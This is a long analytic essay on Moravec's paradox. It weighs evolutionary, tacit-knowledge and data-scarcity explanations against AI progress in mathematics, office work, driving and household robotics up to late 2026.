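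Moravec had noticed the same mismatch in 1998. He wrote that an insect's genome is large enough to specify how each of its hundred thousand nerve cells connects to the others, but a human genome is far too small to do this for a human brain. He compared human brains to blocks of marble that learning carves into individual sculptures. He did not revise his evolutionary argument to account for this.

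If the genome can't store the brain's connections, evolution can only have shaped the brain's general layout, some basic instincts and the method by which it learns. Each person then has to learn to see and move from experience. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at Erdil's rate of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, a brain does between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the age of thirty. Training the leading AI models has taken more than that. According to Epoch AI's data, it took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025.

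These models also learn from much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Erdil attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. If AI systems have at least as much computing power and data as people but still do worse at some tasks, the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks. It does not have better algorithms for every task. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complicated questions about them fairly accurately, which no person can do.

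Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be greatest in skills that are both old and valuable enough for selection to have acted on them strongly. Perception and movement meet both conditions. General reasoning is valuable but too new. Communication is old, but he argues that being good at it brings little advantage in a species whose other members are bad at it, so selection was weak until human culture began to develop quickly.

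The revised argument is better, but it relies on evolutionary history that is hard to check. Nobody has measured how strongly selection acted on communication or eyesight over hundreds of millions of years. Erdil also has to assume that evolution kept improving the old skills instead of reaching the best design early. His main reason for believing this is that current AI does poorly at some tasks, which is part of what he wants to explain. He concedes that this evidence is not decisive.

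Another problem with Erdil's argument is that a good learning method may be useful far beyond the tasks it evolved for. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* notes that human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna but also works for string theory. If people use one general method for both, then selection for better hunters also produced better physicists, and physics should have the advantage that Erdil attributes only to old skills.

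Erdil can answer that the brain uses many algorithms, and that eyes and ears are specialized hardware. The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, but its 750 megabytes could hold a good deal of special design for vision. The disagreement is then about how much human sight and movement depend on such design and how much on general learning, since only the special design would give old skills an advantage over new ones.

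### Why hard tasks look easy

Erdil thinks people misjudge these tasks because they look at how far the best performers are ahead of the average person, or of themselves. They take a wide gap to mean that a task is hard, so they call a task easy when everyone does it about equally well. This explanation does not rely on how much effort a task feels like it takes.

Strong selection over a long time tends to leave only small differences between people. Erdil does not expect genes to make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but he thinks they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. People therefore think chess is harder than language and language is harder than controlling one's muscles, but Erdil believes the true order is the reverse.

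He inferred from this, as a rough rule, that machines should take over a task sooner if the best people are much better at it than typical people after equal training. He used this rule, along with the age of the skills and the available data, to predict that software and research would be automated before plumbing and surgery.

Stuart Buck raised two objections when Erdil's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that walking, using one's hands and speaking seem easy only because nobody remembers learning them in the first few years of life. This explanation is close to what Minsky wrote about children and blocks, and it doesn't depend on evolution. Buck also pointed out that physical ability varies widely, since almost nobody could match Olympic gymnasts or professional basketball players with any amount of training.

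Another reader replied that walking and running are ancient activities, whereas gymnastics and basketball are not. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old might walk the distance in nine, or four and a half times as long. But an ordinary person given four and a half times as long to think as the best chess players would still lose to them. This comparison concerns endurance, so it is weak evidence about finger dexterity, which robots lack most.

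The phrase "after equal training" causes more trouble for Erdil's rule. Almost everyone has practiced walking for years, but very few people have practiced chess for nearly as long. If whole populations played chess from infancy, the gap between average and excellent players might shrink a lot, and without such an experiment it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from evolution. A gap can also be narrow because the task is simple. Adults are all about equally good at tic-tac-toe because they soon learn to play it perfectly, and the game is just as easy for a computer.

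### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Another explanation is that programmers must spell out every step of a task to write a conventional program, and people can't state the steps for much of what they do well. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a person can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. David Autor, an economist at MIT, named this problem Polanyi's paradox in 2014 and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over.

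Autor divides tasks differently from Moravec. Computers had replaced people in routine work with clear instructions, such as office administration and repetitive production, but two other kinds of work had been hard to automate. One was manual work that requires people to recognize what they see and adapt to the situation, such as cleaning, which Moravec would also have expected to be hard. The other was abstract work that calls for intuition, creativity and persuasion. The evolutionary argument implies that abstract work is too new to be especially difficult for machines, whereas Autor thinks it is difficult because the people who do it can't explain how they do it.

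Chess doesn't fit this explanation well. Moravec noted that the mental steps behind good chess and theorem proving are "complex and hidden". Grandmasters therefore have tacit knowledge too, but machines beat them by searching through moves. So tacit knowledge stops a programmer only when there is no other way to get the result.

Learning from examples is another way around the problem. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. The program had learned what makes a good move from a very large number of games, without its programmers writing it down. Programs have since learned to recognize faces and write fluent prose in the same general way. Tacit knowledge therefore explains well why hand-written programs failed at seeing and moving, but not why programs that learn have done so much better with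 pictures and text than with dishes and laundry.

### The shortage of data

*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, attributes the paradox to scarce data. A machine can learn many things that nobody can program, but only from suitable examples. The web contains a vast amount of writing and many pictures with captions and labels, but very little about how hard to press a sponge against a greasy pan. People rarely post such instructions because most already know how to do it and would struggle to put it into words.

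Tacit knowledge is thus one cause of the shortage. A person's best description of a physical skill is of limited use even to another person, who still has to practice, and it is of less use to a robot. Telling a robot to start making a sandwich by picking up the knife does not help if it has never learned to hold one.

In the abstract of a talk at NYU, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, converted words and images into time and estimated that the data behind current language and vision models amounts to around 100,000 years' worth. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, Goldberg and Euchner (2026) describe the recordings of real physical interaction available for robots as a thin slice by comparison, especially for tasks that need dexterity.

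Physical Intelligence reported an experiment that supports the explanation. It trained two models on the same household tasks, but only one had already learned from a wide range of other robot tasks. That model succeeded 52% of the time on average, and the other never succeeded. The result shows that experience with robots matters, but the earlier training added computing as well as data, so the company did not isolate the effect of data. Some failures had nothing to do with data or computing. For example, the robot could not turn a shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

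Children are a problem for this explanation, because they learn to pick up cups, stack blocks and open doors within a few years, which is tiny compared with 100,000 years of experience. So the shortage matters only because machines learn much less from each example than people do. Scarce data may be the immediate obstacle, but why machines need so much of it is a question about learning methods, which is where Erdil thinks evolution gave the brain its advantage.

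### Which explanation fits the order of events?

One can compare the explanations by looking at which abilities machines have gained, and when. Programs became about as good as people at recognizing objects in photographs in the 2010s. Fluent conversation followed in the early 2020s. By the end of 2025, no robot could reliably do most household chores.

| Explanation | Order one would expect | Fit with events |
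|---|---|---|
| Age of the skill | Language, then vision and household robots | Wrong about vision |
| Computing power | Vision, then household robots, then humanlike reasoning and conversation | Wrong about robots |
| Tacit knowledge | No clear order | Explains only why hand-written programs failed |
| Scarce data | Vision and language, then household robots | Right |

Erdil argues that chatbots arrived before household robots, as his theory would lead one to expect, because language is much newer than movement. But vision is also ancient and under strong selection, and machines became good at recognizing objects before they could hold a conversation. He could reasonably reply that labeling photographs is only a small part of seeing, or that there were plenty of photographs to learn from. The second reply uses data to explain a case that the evolutionary argument gets wrong, although Erdil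 does include the amount of available data in his forecasts.

In 2000, Moravec published a different order for robots' abilities, based on his computing estimates. He thought that "universal robots" with about 5,000 MIPS, as much as a lizard, might be ready by 2010 and able to do almost any simple chore. Robots with the power of a mouse would learn from experience, and robots with the power of a monkey would rehearse tasks mentally and answer simple questions about what they had done. Only the fourth generation, with 100 million MIPS, would reason abstractly as people do. This order is also hard to reconcile with his picture of the landscape, in which the water would reach hand-eye coordination near the end, unless simple chores need much less hand-eye coordination than people have.

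Machines could discuss philosophy before they could reliably empty a dishwasher. Moravec's plan depended on programmers writing an application for each chore, and he expected the first robots to handle only situations that their programs explicitly covered. Polanyi's paradox is a good explanation of why this didn't work. The robots may have had enough computing power, but nobody could write down the knowledge needed for the chores.

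Autor's version held up less well once programs could learn from examples. He described visual recognition and language understanding as hard to automate, and machines have made rapid progress at both. The knowledge behind these skills is still tacit, but large collections of pictures and text turned out to contain enough of it for a program to learn.

The shortage of data fits all three dates best, since pictures and text were plentiful and recordings of physical work were not. It does not explain why vision came before language, because the web had plenty of both pictures and text. Physical Intelligence also had the advantage of already knowing the order when it offered this explanation in 2025, whereas Moravec forecast dates that could turn out wrong.

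The three abilities also had to meet different standards. A chatbot can be useful even if it often makes mistakes, because a person can read an answer and ignore it. Moravec found that buyers of industrial robots wanted at least six months between failures. They rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Household robots may therefore have been delayed partly by the need for reliability, which none of the four explanations covers.

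More data should help separate the explanations. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Goldberg favors collecting it from robots that already do paid work, using conventional engineering to make them useful enough to sell in the meantime. If robots with far more experience soon handle unfamiliar objects well, scarcity of data was the main obstacle. If they still do much worse than people, the case for some special advantage in the human brain becomes stronger. They might also succeed but need thousands of times as much practice as a child. In that case, a lack of data would explain what held robots back, and Erdil could still be right about why people need so little practice.

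## Whether reasoning was ever easy for machines

Most people who discuss Moravec's paradox ask why seeing and moving are hard for machines and assume that reasoning is easy. Moravec based the claim about reasoning on programs from the 1960s and 1970s that proved theorems, played checkers and made plans. Those programs did reason, but only about small worlds that their programmers had described completely.

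### How STRIPS stacked blocks

STRIPS, the program that made plans for the robot Shakey, is a good example. It stored a situation as a list of facts. Suppose that blocks A and B stand on a table and block C is on top of A. The list would be:

- A is on the table.
- B is on the table.
- C is on A.
- Nothing is on B.
- Nothing is on C.

The program can move one block at a time. The preconditions of a move are that nothing is on top of the block being moved or on top of the block it will be placed on. The table always has room. The effects of a move are the facts it deletes from the list and the facts it adds. Moving C to the table deletes "C is on A" and adds "C is on the table" and "Nothing is on A".

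Suppose the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The program looks for a fact in the goal that is missing from the list, finds an action that would add it, and treats that action's unmet preconditions as new, smaller goals. To put A on B, it must first clear A, so it plans to move C to the table and then A onto B.

The program still has to put B on C, but A is now on top of B. It must take A off, put B on C and then put A back, so it finishes the tower in five moves. Three are enough: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. Starting with B on C doesn't help, because that leaves A at the bottom of the pile. Researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after the MIT computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Later planning programs avoided the problem by working on both parts of the goal together.

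A more serious problem was the number of possibilities. Three blocks can stand in 13 different arrangements, ten blocks in about 59 million, and twenty in about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>. A computer that examined a billion arrangements a second would need about ten thousand years to get through all the arrangements of twenty blocks. A program can avoid this search by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the tower from the bottom up. But somebody has to think of that shortcut and program it, and a different kind of problem needs a different shortcut.

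The other problem was common sense. In STRIPS, an action changed only the facts in its list of effects. That works for imaginary blocks, but pulling a tablecloth also moves the plates. Preconditions are just as hard to list completely. Before pouring wine, a waiter needs a glass that is upright, empty and not cracked. Nobody could write down everything else that might be wrong with the glass, though people handle such cases without a list.

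Programs that worked with language had the same difficulty. In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the example of councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" advocated violence. The grammar allows "they" to be either group, but readers can tell it means the demonstrators from what they know about councils and demonstrations. In 2018, programs still did very poorly on tests of such sentences. The Cyc project began writing down common sense by hand in 1984, and after decades of work its millions of entries still fell far short of a child's understanding of everyday life.

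### Narayanan's case against a separate skill

Narayanan, who objected to the paradox's selected examples, also thinks its account of reasoning contradicts itself. Reasoning about open-ended problems requires common sense, which believers in the paradox count among the things that are easy for people and hard for machines. So they can't also hold that reasoning in general is easy for machines.

This is a good objection to the popular version of the paradox. It is weaker against Moravec's own view, because he thought computers had caught up only in narrow kinds of reasoning and were still far behind people in common sense.

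Narayanan goes further and suggests that there may be no general skill called reasoning. If there were one, a machine excellent at chess should have had a head start in law or medicine, but Deep Blue had none. He also cites Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and then disappointed its users in less predictable settings.

He proposes that two practical limits, rather than a general skill, determine how well a machine can reason. One is whether anything can check its answers automatically. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn each result immediately, but a program that writes millions of legal arguments can't learn as quickly which were good, because courts are slow and judges disagree. The other limit is knowledge, since a machine can't work out the effect of an untested drug by reasoning.

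Both limits apply to people too, so Narayanan doubted that AI would soon become superhuman at reasoning. In January 2026 he wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved".

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a closed domain, since its rules are fixed and anybody can in principle check a proof. But it is less narrow than chess, because a proof can be any length and may depend on an idea nobody has had before. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prized the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, partly because they expected a proof to need new mathematics or an unknown connection between two existing fields.

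Language models approach such problems very differently from STRIPS. They learn a great deal of everyday and technical knowledge from human text, without anyone having to turn it into rules. Developers then give a model problems with checkable answers, let it make many attempts, and adjust it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This second stage depends on the automatic checking that Narayanan considers important.

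FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best model could solve about 5% of them when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised version, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. AI models had by then solved every problem in the set at least once, and Epoch AI declared it saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

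Those problems had known answers, but models were also solving problems that no mathematician had solved. On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. A month later the company released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Most were general proofs, and only about a fifth were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many candidates.

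The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude. According to his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, but it is hard to say how far Claude would have got without him.

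Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. No human could have checked it line by line in a reasonable time, but within a day volunteers had verified it by machine. They describe four checks in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

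1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had examined it.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and produced the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

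Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what mathematicians intended. Once they have done so, checking the proof takes little time. The MIT mathematician Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

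Automatic checking also shows which answers to throw away. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) notes that Lean is a much stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Only 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 by the time Leech and colleagues wrote a few days later. Mathematicians working without AI also make mistakes, but they don't usually give others hundreds of papers to read in a day.

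Even so, a problem can be hard when its answers are easy to check. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them from a list of 652 for their interest and difficulty. Five models tried to settle each one in Lean, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. The score is much lower than the headlines of 2026 suggest, partly because the test counts every failure and companies seldom announce theirs. OpenAI's October release did give a total, and its model had produced full solutions to about 6% of the problems it attempted.

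### Work that no program can check

Office work is a better test of open-ended reasoning. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against Epoch's standards for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. It stresses that this does not amount to doing 65% of the job, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

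The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A competent researcher would have suspected the setup. GPT-6 Astra presumably had the knowledge that a model can't answer if it runs out of room, which is routine in AI research, but it failed to apply it. STRIPS had a different weakness, because it had no such knowledge to apply.

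Newer models did not change the overall result. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. But the evidence comes from a few tasks at one organization. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the original set because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Removing it is reasonable in a test of what models still can't do, but it lowers the average score, much as Narayanan says researchers' choice of tasks distorts the paradox.

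Another tester, Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, was more impressed. He defined artificial general intelligence as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met this definition. The model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but he found its weaknesses harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors.

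In science, the best results are in the fields closest to mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, a field where other physicists can check a derivation without running an experiment. He also described original academic research that the model did for Mollick as interesting and useful. That is one reader's opinion of one project, but Narayanan had called this sort of work unsolved ten months earlier.

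Evidence about law is thinner. GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, but that ranking does not show whether a law firm could rely on it. They also called the model bad at software engineering, although programmers can test code automatically. So the ease of checking answers does not fully explain which tasks a model does well.

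### What the computing figures show

Moravec claimed that formal reasoning needs little computation, but the AI systems that did mathematics in 2026 used an enormous amount. A computer like those of his early career, running a million instructions a second, would need about 16 trillion years to perform the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations used to train Grok 4. The mathematics of 2026 therefore does not prove him right that abstract thought is not intrinsically difficult.

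The models also learned from human-written text, including a large part of the mathematical literature, so people had already done some of the reasoning. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by Tao, note that it can be hard to tell how far an AI's solution recombines published results. Human mathematicians recombine published results too, but if a machine needs centuries of other people's proofs to succeed, its success does not show that reasoning is simple.

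By Epoch AI's figures, the largest robot models typically used about 1% as much training computation as the leading models in other fields. With Grok 4 as the benchmark, that is about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that reasoning needs a hundred times as much computation as handling objects, the reverse of what Moravec claimed.

The comparison can't support that conclusion. The robot models do not yet match people, so their training figures show how much computing developers used, not how much it would take to match people. Developers had little robot data to train on, and more computing would not have made up for that. The language models learned to translate, write code and recall facts as well as to reason, and nobody knows how to divide the total computing among these skills. Many robot models also start from an already trained vision and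 language model, so the two kinds are not entirely separate. The figures do show that machines became good at open-ended conversation and research mathematics only with very large amounts of computing.

Moravec's estimates were for running a program, so the cost of *using* a trained model is a closer comparison. Leech and colleagues put each of OpenAI's October results at very roughly 1 million to 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A model does about two operations per token for each parameter, or adjustable number, that it uses. Suppose it uses 100 billion parameters and 10 million tokens:

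2 × 100 billion × 10 million = 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations

Moravec thought that finding objects in a cluttered scene would take 10<sup>10</sup> instructions a second. At that rate, the computing used to produce one mathematical result would run a robot's object-finding program for about six years. This figure relies on a guess at the number of parameters, but a tenth as many would still give more than seven months.

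This still doesn't refute the claim about how much computing reasoning needs, which compared seeing with the reasoning of ordinary adults, very few of whom could prove a new theorem. It also measures the computing used by only one method, and a better one might need much less. Arithmetic shows how much the method matters. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years earlier people mocked leading models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly with a tiny fraction of the computing.

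### Which parts of Narayanan's argument survive

The results of 2026 count most heavily against Narayanan's doubts about superhuman reasoning. People had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and OpenAI's model produced hundreds of results on open problems in a single release. Machines can now do things in mathematics that no person has managed. His remark that symbolic reasoning works only in closed and very narrow domains is still true of the older programs it described. But it would have been wrong to extend it to AI in general, because modern mathematics is not a narrow domain.

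His explanation in terms of checking holds up better than his prediction, since automatic checking works best in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thinks this includes improving AI itself, so the limit gives him little comfort. Automatic checking also has limits within mathematics. Lean could confirm the Riemann proof in a day, but it could not explain the proof's ideas, and Williams expected mathematicians to spend months looking for them.

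The suggestion that reasoning is not a separate skill is harder to judge. In its favor, the breakthroughs came from models trained on many kinds of human writing, not from pure reasoning programs like STRIPS. That training also gave the models much of the common sense that earlier programs lacked, and current models can usually tell who "they" refers to in Winograd's sentence. But Narayanan also suspects that a machine can't learn abstract reasoning without the older abilities of animal brains. Claude has never had a body, yet it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. It seems to have been able to get whatever it needed of those abilities from text and pictures.

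Models that excel at mathematics are also much better than earlier models at research and office work, but they have improved less there. If reasoning were a single skill, one would expect them to be excellent at all three. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The Epoch tests suggest a gap like this, though they can't show whether it comes from separate skills or from a shortage of good feedback on open-ended work.

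Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't weaken Narayanan's point about missing knowledge. The proof required no new measurements, whereas finding out whether a drug works still requires giving it to patients.

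## How far machines have caught up in seeing, driving and handling objects

Machines have also improved at the skills Moravec thought hardest to build, though some of these skills are much further along than others. In the 2010s, programs became about as good as people at naming objects in photographs. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers. Robots pick goods in some warehouses and fold towels in some laundries, but they still fail at many simple chores in unfamiliar homes.

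### Recognizing objects

The program that drove the Stanford Cart looked for corners because Moravec had written it that way. For most vision programs before 2012, researchers also chose the features that seemed to matter, such as edges and textures, and the program learned at most how much weight to give each one.

In deep learning, the program learns the features too. A neural network takes in the numbers that make up a picture and passes them through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and combines the results. The last layer gives a score to every possible label, such as "cat" or "teapot". During training, a procedure compares the scores with the correct label and changes the weights slightly to raise that label's score. After millions of corrections, the early layers usually respond to edges and patches of color, and the later ones to larger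 parts such as eyes or wheels.

By about 1990 researchers were using small networks of this kind to read handwritten digits. To recognize objects in ordinary photographs, they needed far more labeled pictures and far more computing. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues supplied the pictures with ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that they paid people online to label. The computing came from graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. These chips do the same simple calculation for many points on the screen at once, and neural networks need much the same kind of calculation.

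In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a network on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, using two graphics cards for less than a week. That year's ImageNet contest allowed five guesses per photograph from a list of 1,000 labels. Their network missed the right label about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the best rival program. By 2015 the best programs missed it less than 4% of the time, while a person who had practiced the task missed it about 5% of the time.

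The 2012 network did about 1.4 billion operations to label one photograph. Moravec had estimated that finding objects in clutter would take 10<sup>10</sup> instructions a second, and a computer of that speed could label about seven photographs a second. But training the network, which Moravec's estimate did not include, took roughly 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, or about a year and a half on the same computer.

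The contest results do not mean that programs saw as well as people. More than a hundred of the 1,000 labels were dog breeds, and few people can tell that many apart, so a program could beat a person overall and still make mistakes that no person would make.

Naming the main object in a photograph is also only a small part of seeing. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) lists several visual tasks that remain unsolved, such as picking out an object in a crowded scene, working out where to grasp it, and judging where to step without knocking something over. Robots need these skills for most chores. Photographs from the web are of limited help because, as Physical Intelligence points out, current vision models still learn largely from captions and labels. A caption may mention a jug on a shelf, but seldom which side of the jug a hand could reach.

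### Driving

Driving requires a machine to see, steer and predict what other people will do. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the longest published record. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver when it published new safety figures in September 2026. They had been in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%.

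Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers, or 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles. Loupia reports that the difference was larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. The reduction was 95% for serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

The figure for human drivers has to be an estimate, because nobody can send ordinary drivers on the same trips. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, also found that Waymo crashed less often. The study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin, Texas, was apparently an exception,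 judging by the title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on human crashes are easy to get, whereas data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through. The records can also differ in what counts as a crash and who reports it. For example, drivers often settle a scraped bumper between themselves without reporting it. These differences matter less for serious crashes, which seldom go unrecorded and for which Waymo's advantage is greatest. Waymo's cars are therefore probably safer than human drivers on the roads they use, though exactly how much safer is uncertain.

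A low crash rate does not show that the cars can handle everything an ordinary driver can, because it is an average over hundreds of millions of mostly uneventful miles. Almost any licensed driver understands what a line of police cars across the road means, but such scenes are so rare that the cars could handle them badly without raising the average much.

### Holson's household tasks

Robots are further behind at handling objects, but they have recently improved faster than at least one specialist expected. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of 15 challenges in five groups. He demonstrated the tasks himself and tried to rank them by how hard they would be for robots.

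| Group | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Open a door with a round knob | Push through a self-closing door | Go through a self-closing door while holding it open |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Unlock a door with a key |
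| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-poop bag | Peel an orange |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter | Wash peanut butter off the robot's own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

The robot had to be general-purpose and work without human control. It could take up to ten times as long as Holson took, and its makers had to submit an uncut video at normal speed.

Holson expected robots to manage some bronze tasks within a month or two and most of the silver and gold ones in the following six months. He thought the hardest might take a year or a year and a half. Physical Intelligence published its results in December 2025, about three months after he set the challenge. Its robots had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, according to *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a Scientific American interview with Holson.

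Holson had chosen tasks that he thought robots, like people, would need a sense of touch to do, such as putting a key in a lock or spreading peanut butter. But Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors. A wrist camera shows the rubber fingers bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the model can estimate the force from those images. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

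To teach the robot each task, a person operated it by remote control, often hundreds of times. The company then used the recordings to adjust a robot foundation model, a large model already trained on many other robot tasks. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new recordings. On average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. The model without the earlier robot training got only 9% of the way.

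Even specialists found it hard to say which tasks would be difficult. Physical Intelligence considers making a peanut butter sandwich, a silver task, harder than using a key, a gold task. It also changed some of Holson's tasks slightly. Its robot picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had imagined a person handing it over. The robot needed a metal tool to peel an orange, which broke the rules, and the company did not count that as a success.

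In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, Holson listed the first-round tasks that no robot had completed. None had hung up a dress shirt or peeled an orange without a tool. The silver door task was also unclaimed, even though a robot had completed the harder gold one, so some tasks may have been left only because no company had tried them.

Holson then set 15 harder tasks. Unlike the first round, several require quick movement, such as catching an egg, hammering in a nail and throwing a yo-yo. Others are hard for people too. Many cooks fail to separate an egg yolk using the shell, and Holson can slide a fried egg onto a plate without breaking it only two times out of three. He described the robots of the time as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer".

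The results led Holson to shorten his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He told Scientific American that the main obstacles are reliability and safety. A robot that works in the laboratory might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and in his experience each step toward handling such variety takes about ten times as much data. He also pointed to Waymo, whose cars were on the road in 2009, 15 years before he could buy a ride in one.

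Legs make safety a particular problem for humanoid robots. A heavy robot may have to swing a leg forward very fast to avoid falling, and the leg could hit somebody. If the robot loses power, it falls over. Holson prefers wheeled robots with arms and a head, though Newman notes that these can't climb stairs or step over clutter.

### Epoch AI's review of robots at work

Holson's tasks show what robots can do under favorable conditions. Epoch AI examined what they could do well enough to be useful. For *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation on the best performance by any robot that works without human control. They used five grades:

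1. **Early research:** robots have done only fragments of the task.
2. **Significant limits in the lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe restrictions.
3. **Validated in the lab:** robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in a controlled setting.
4. **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or role.
5. **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value.

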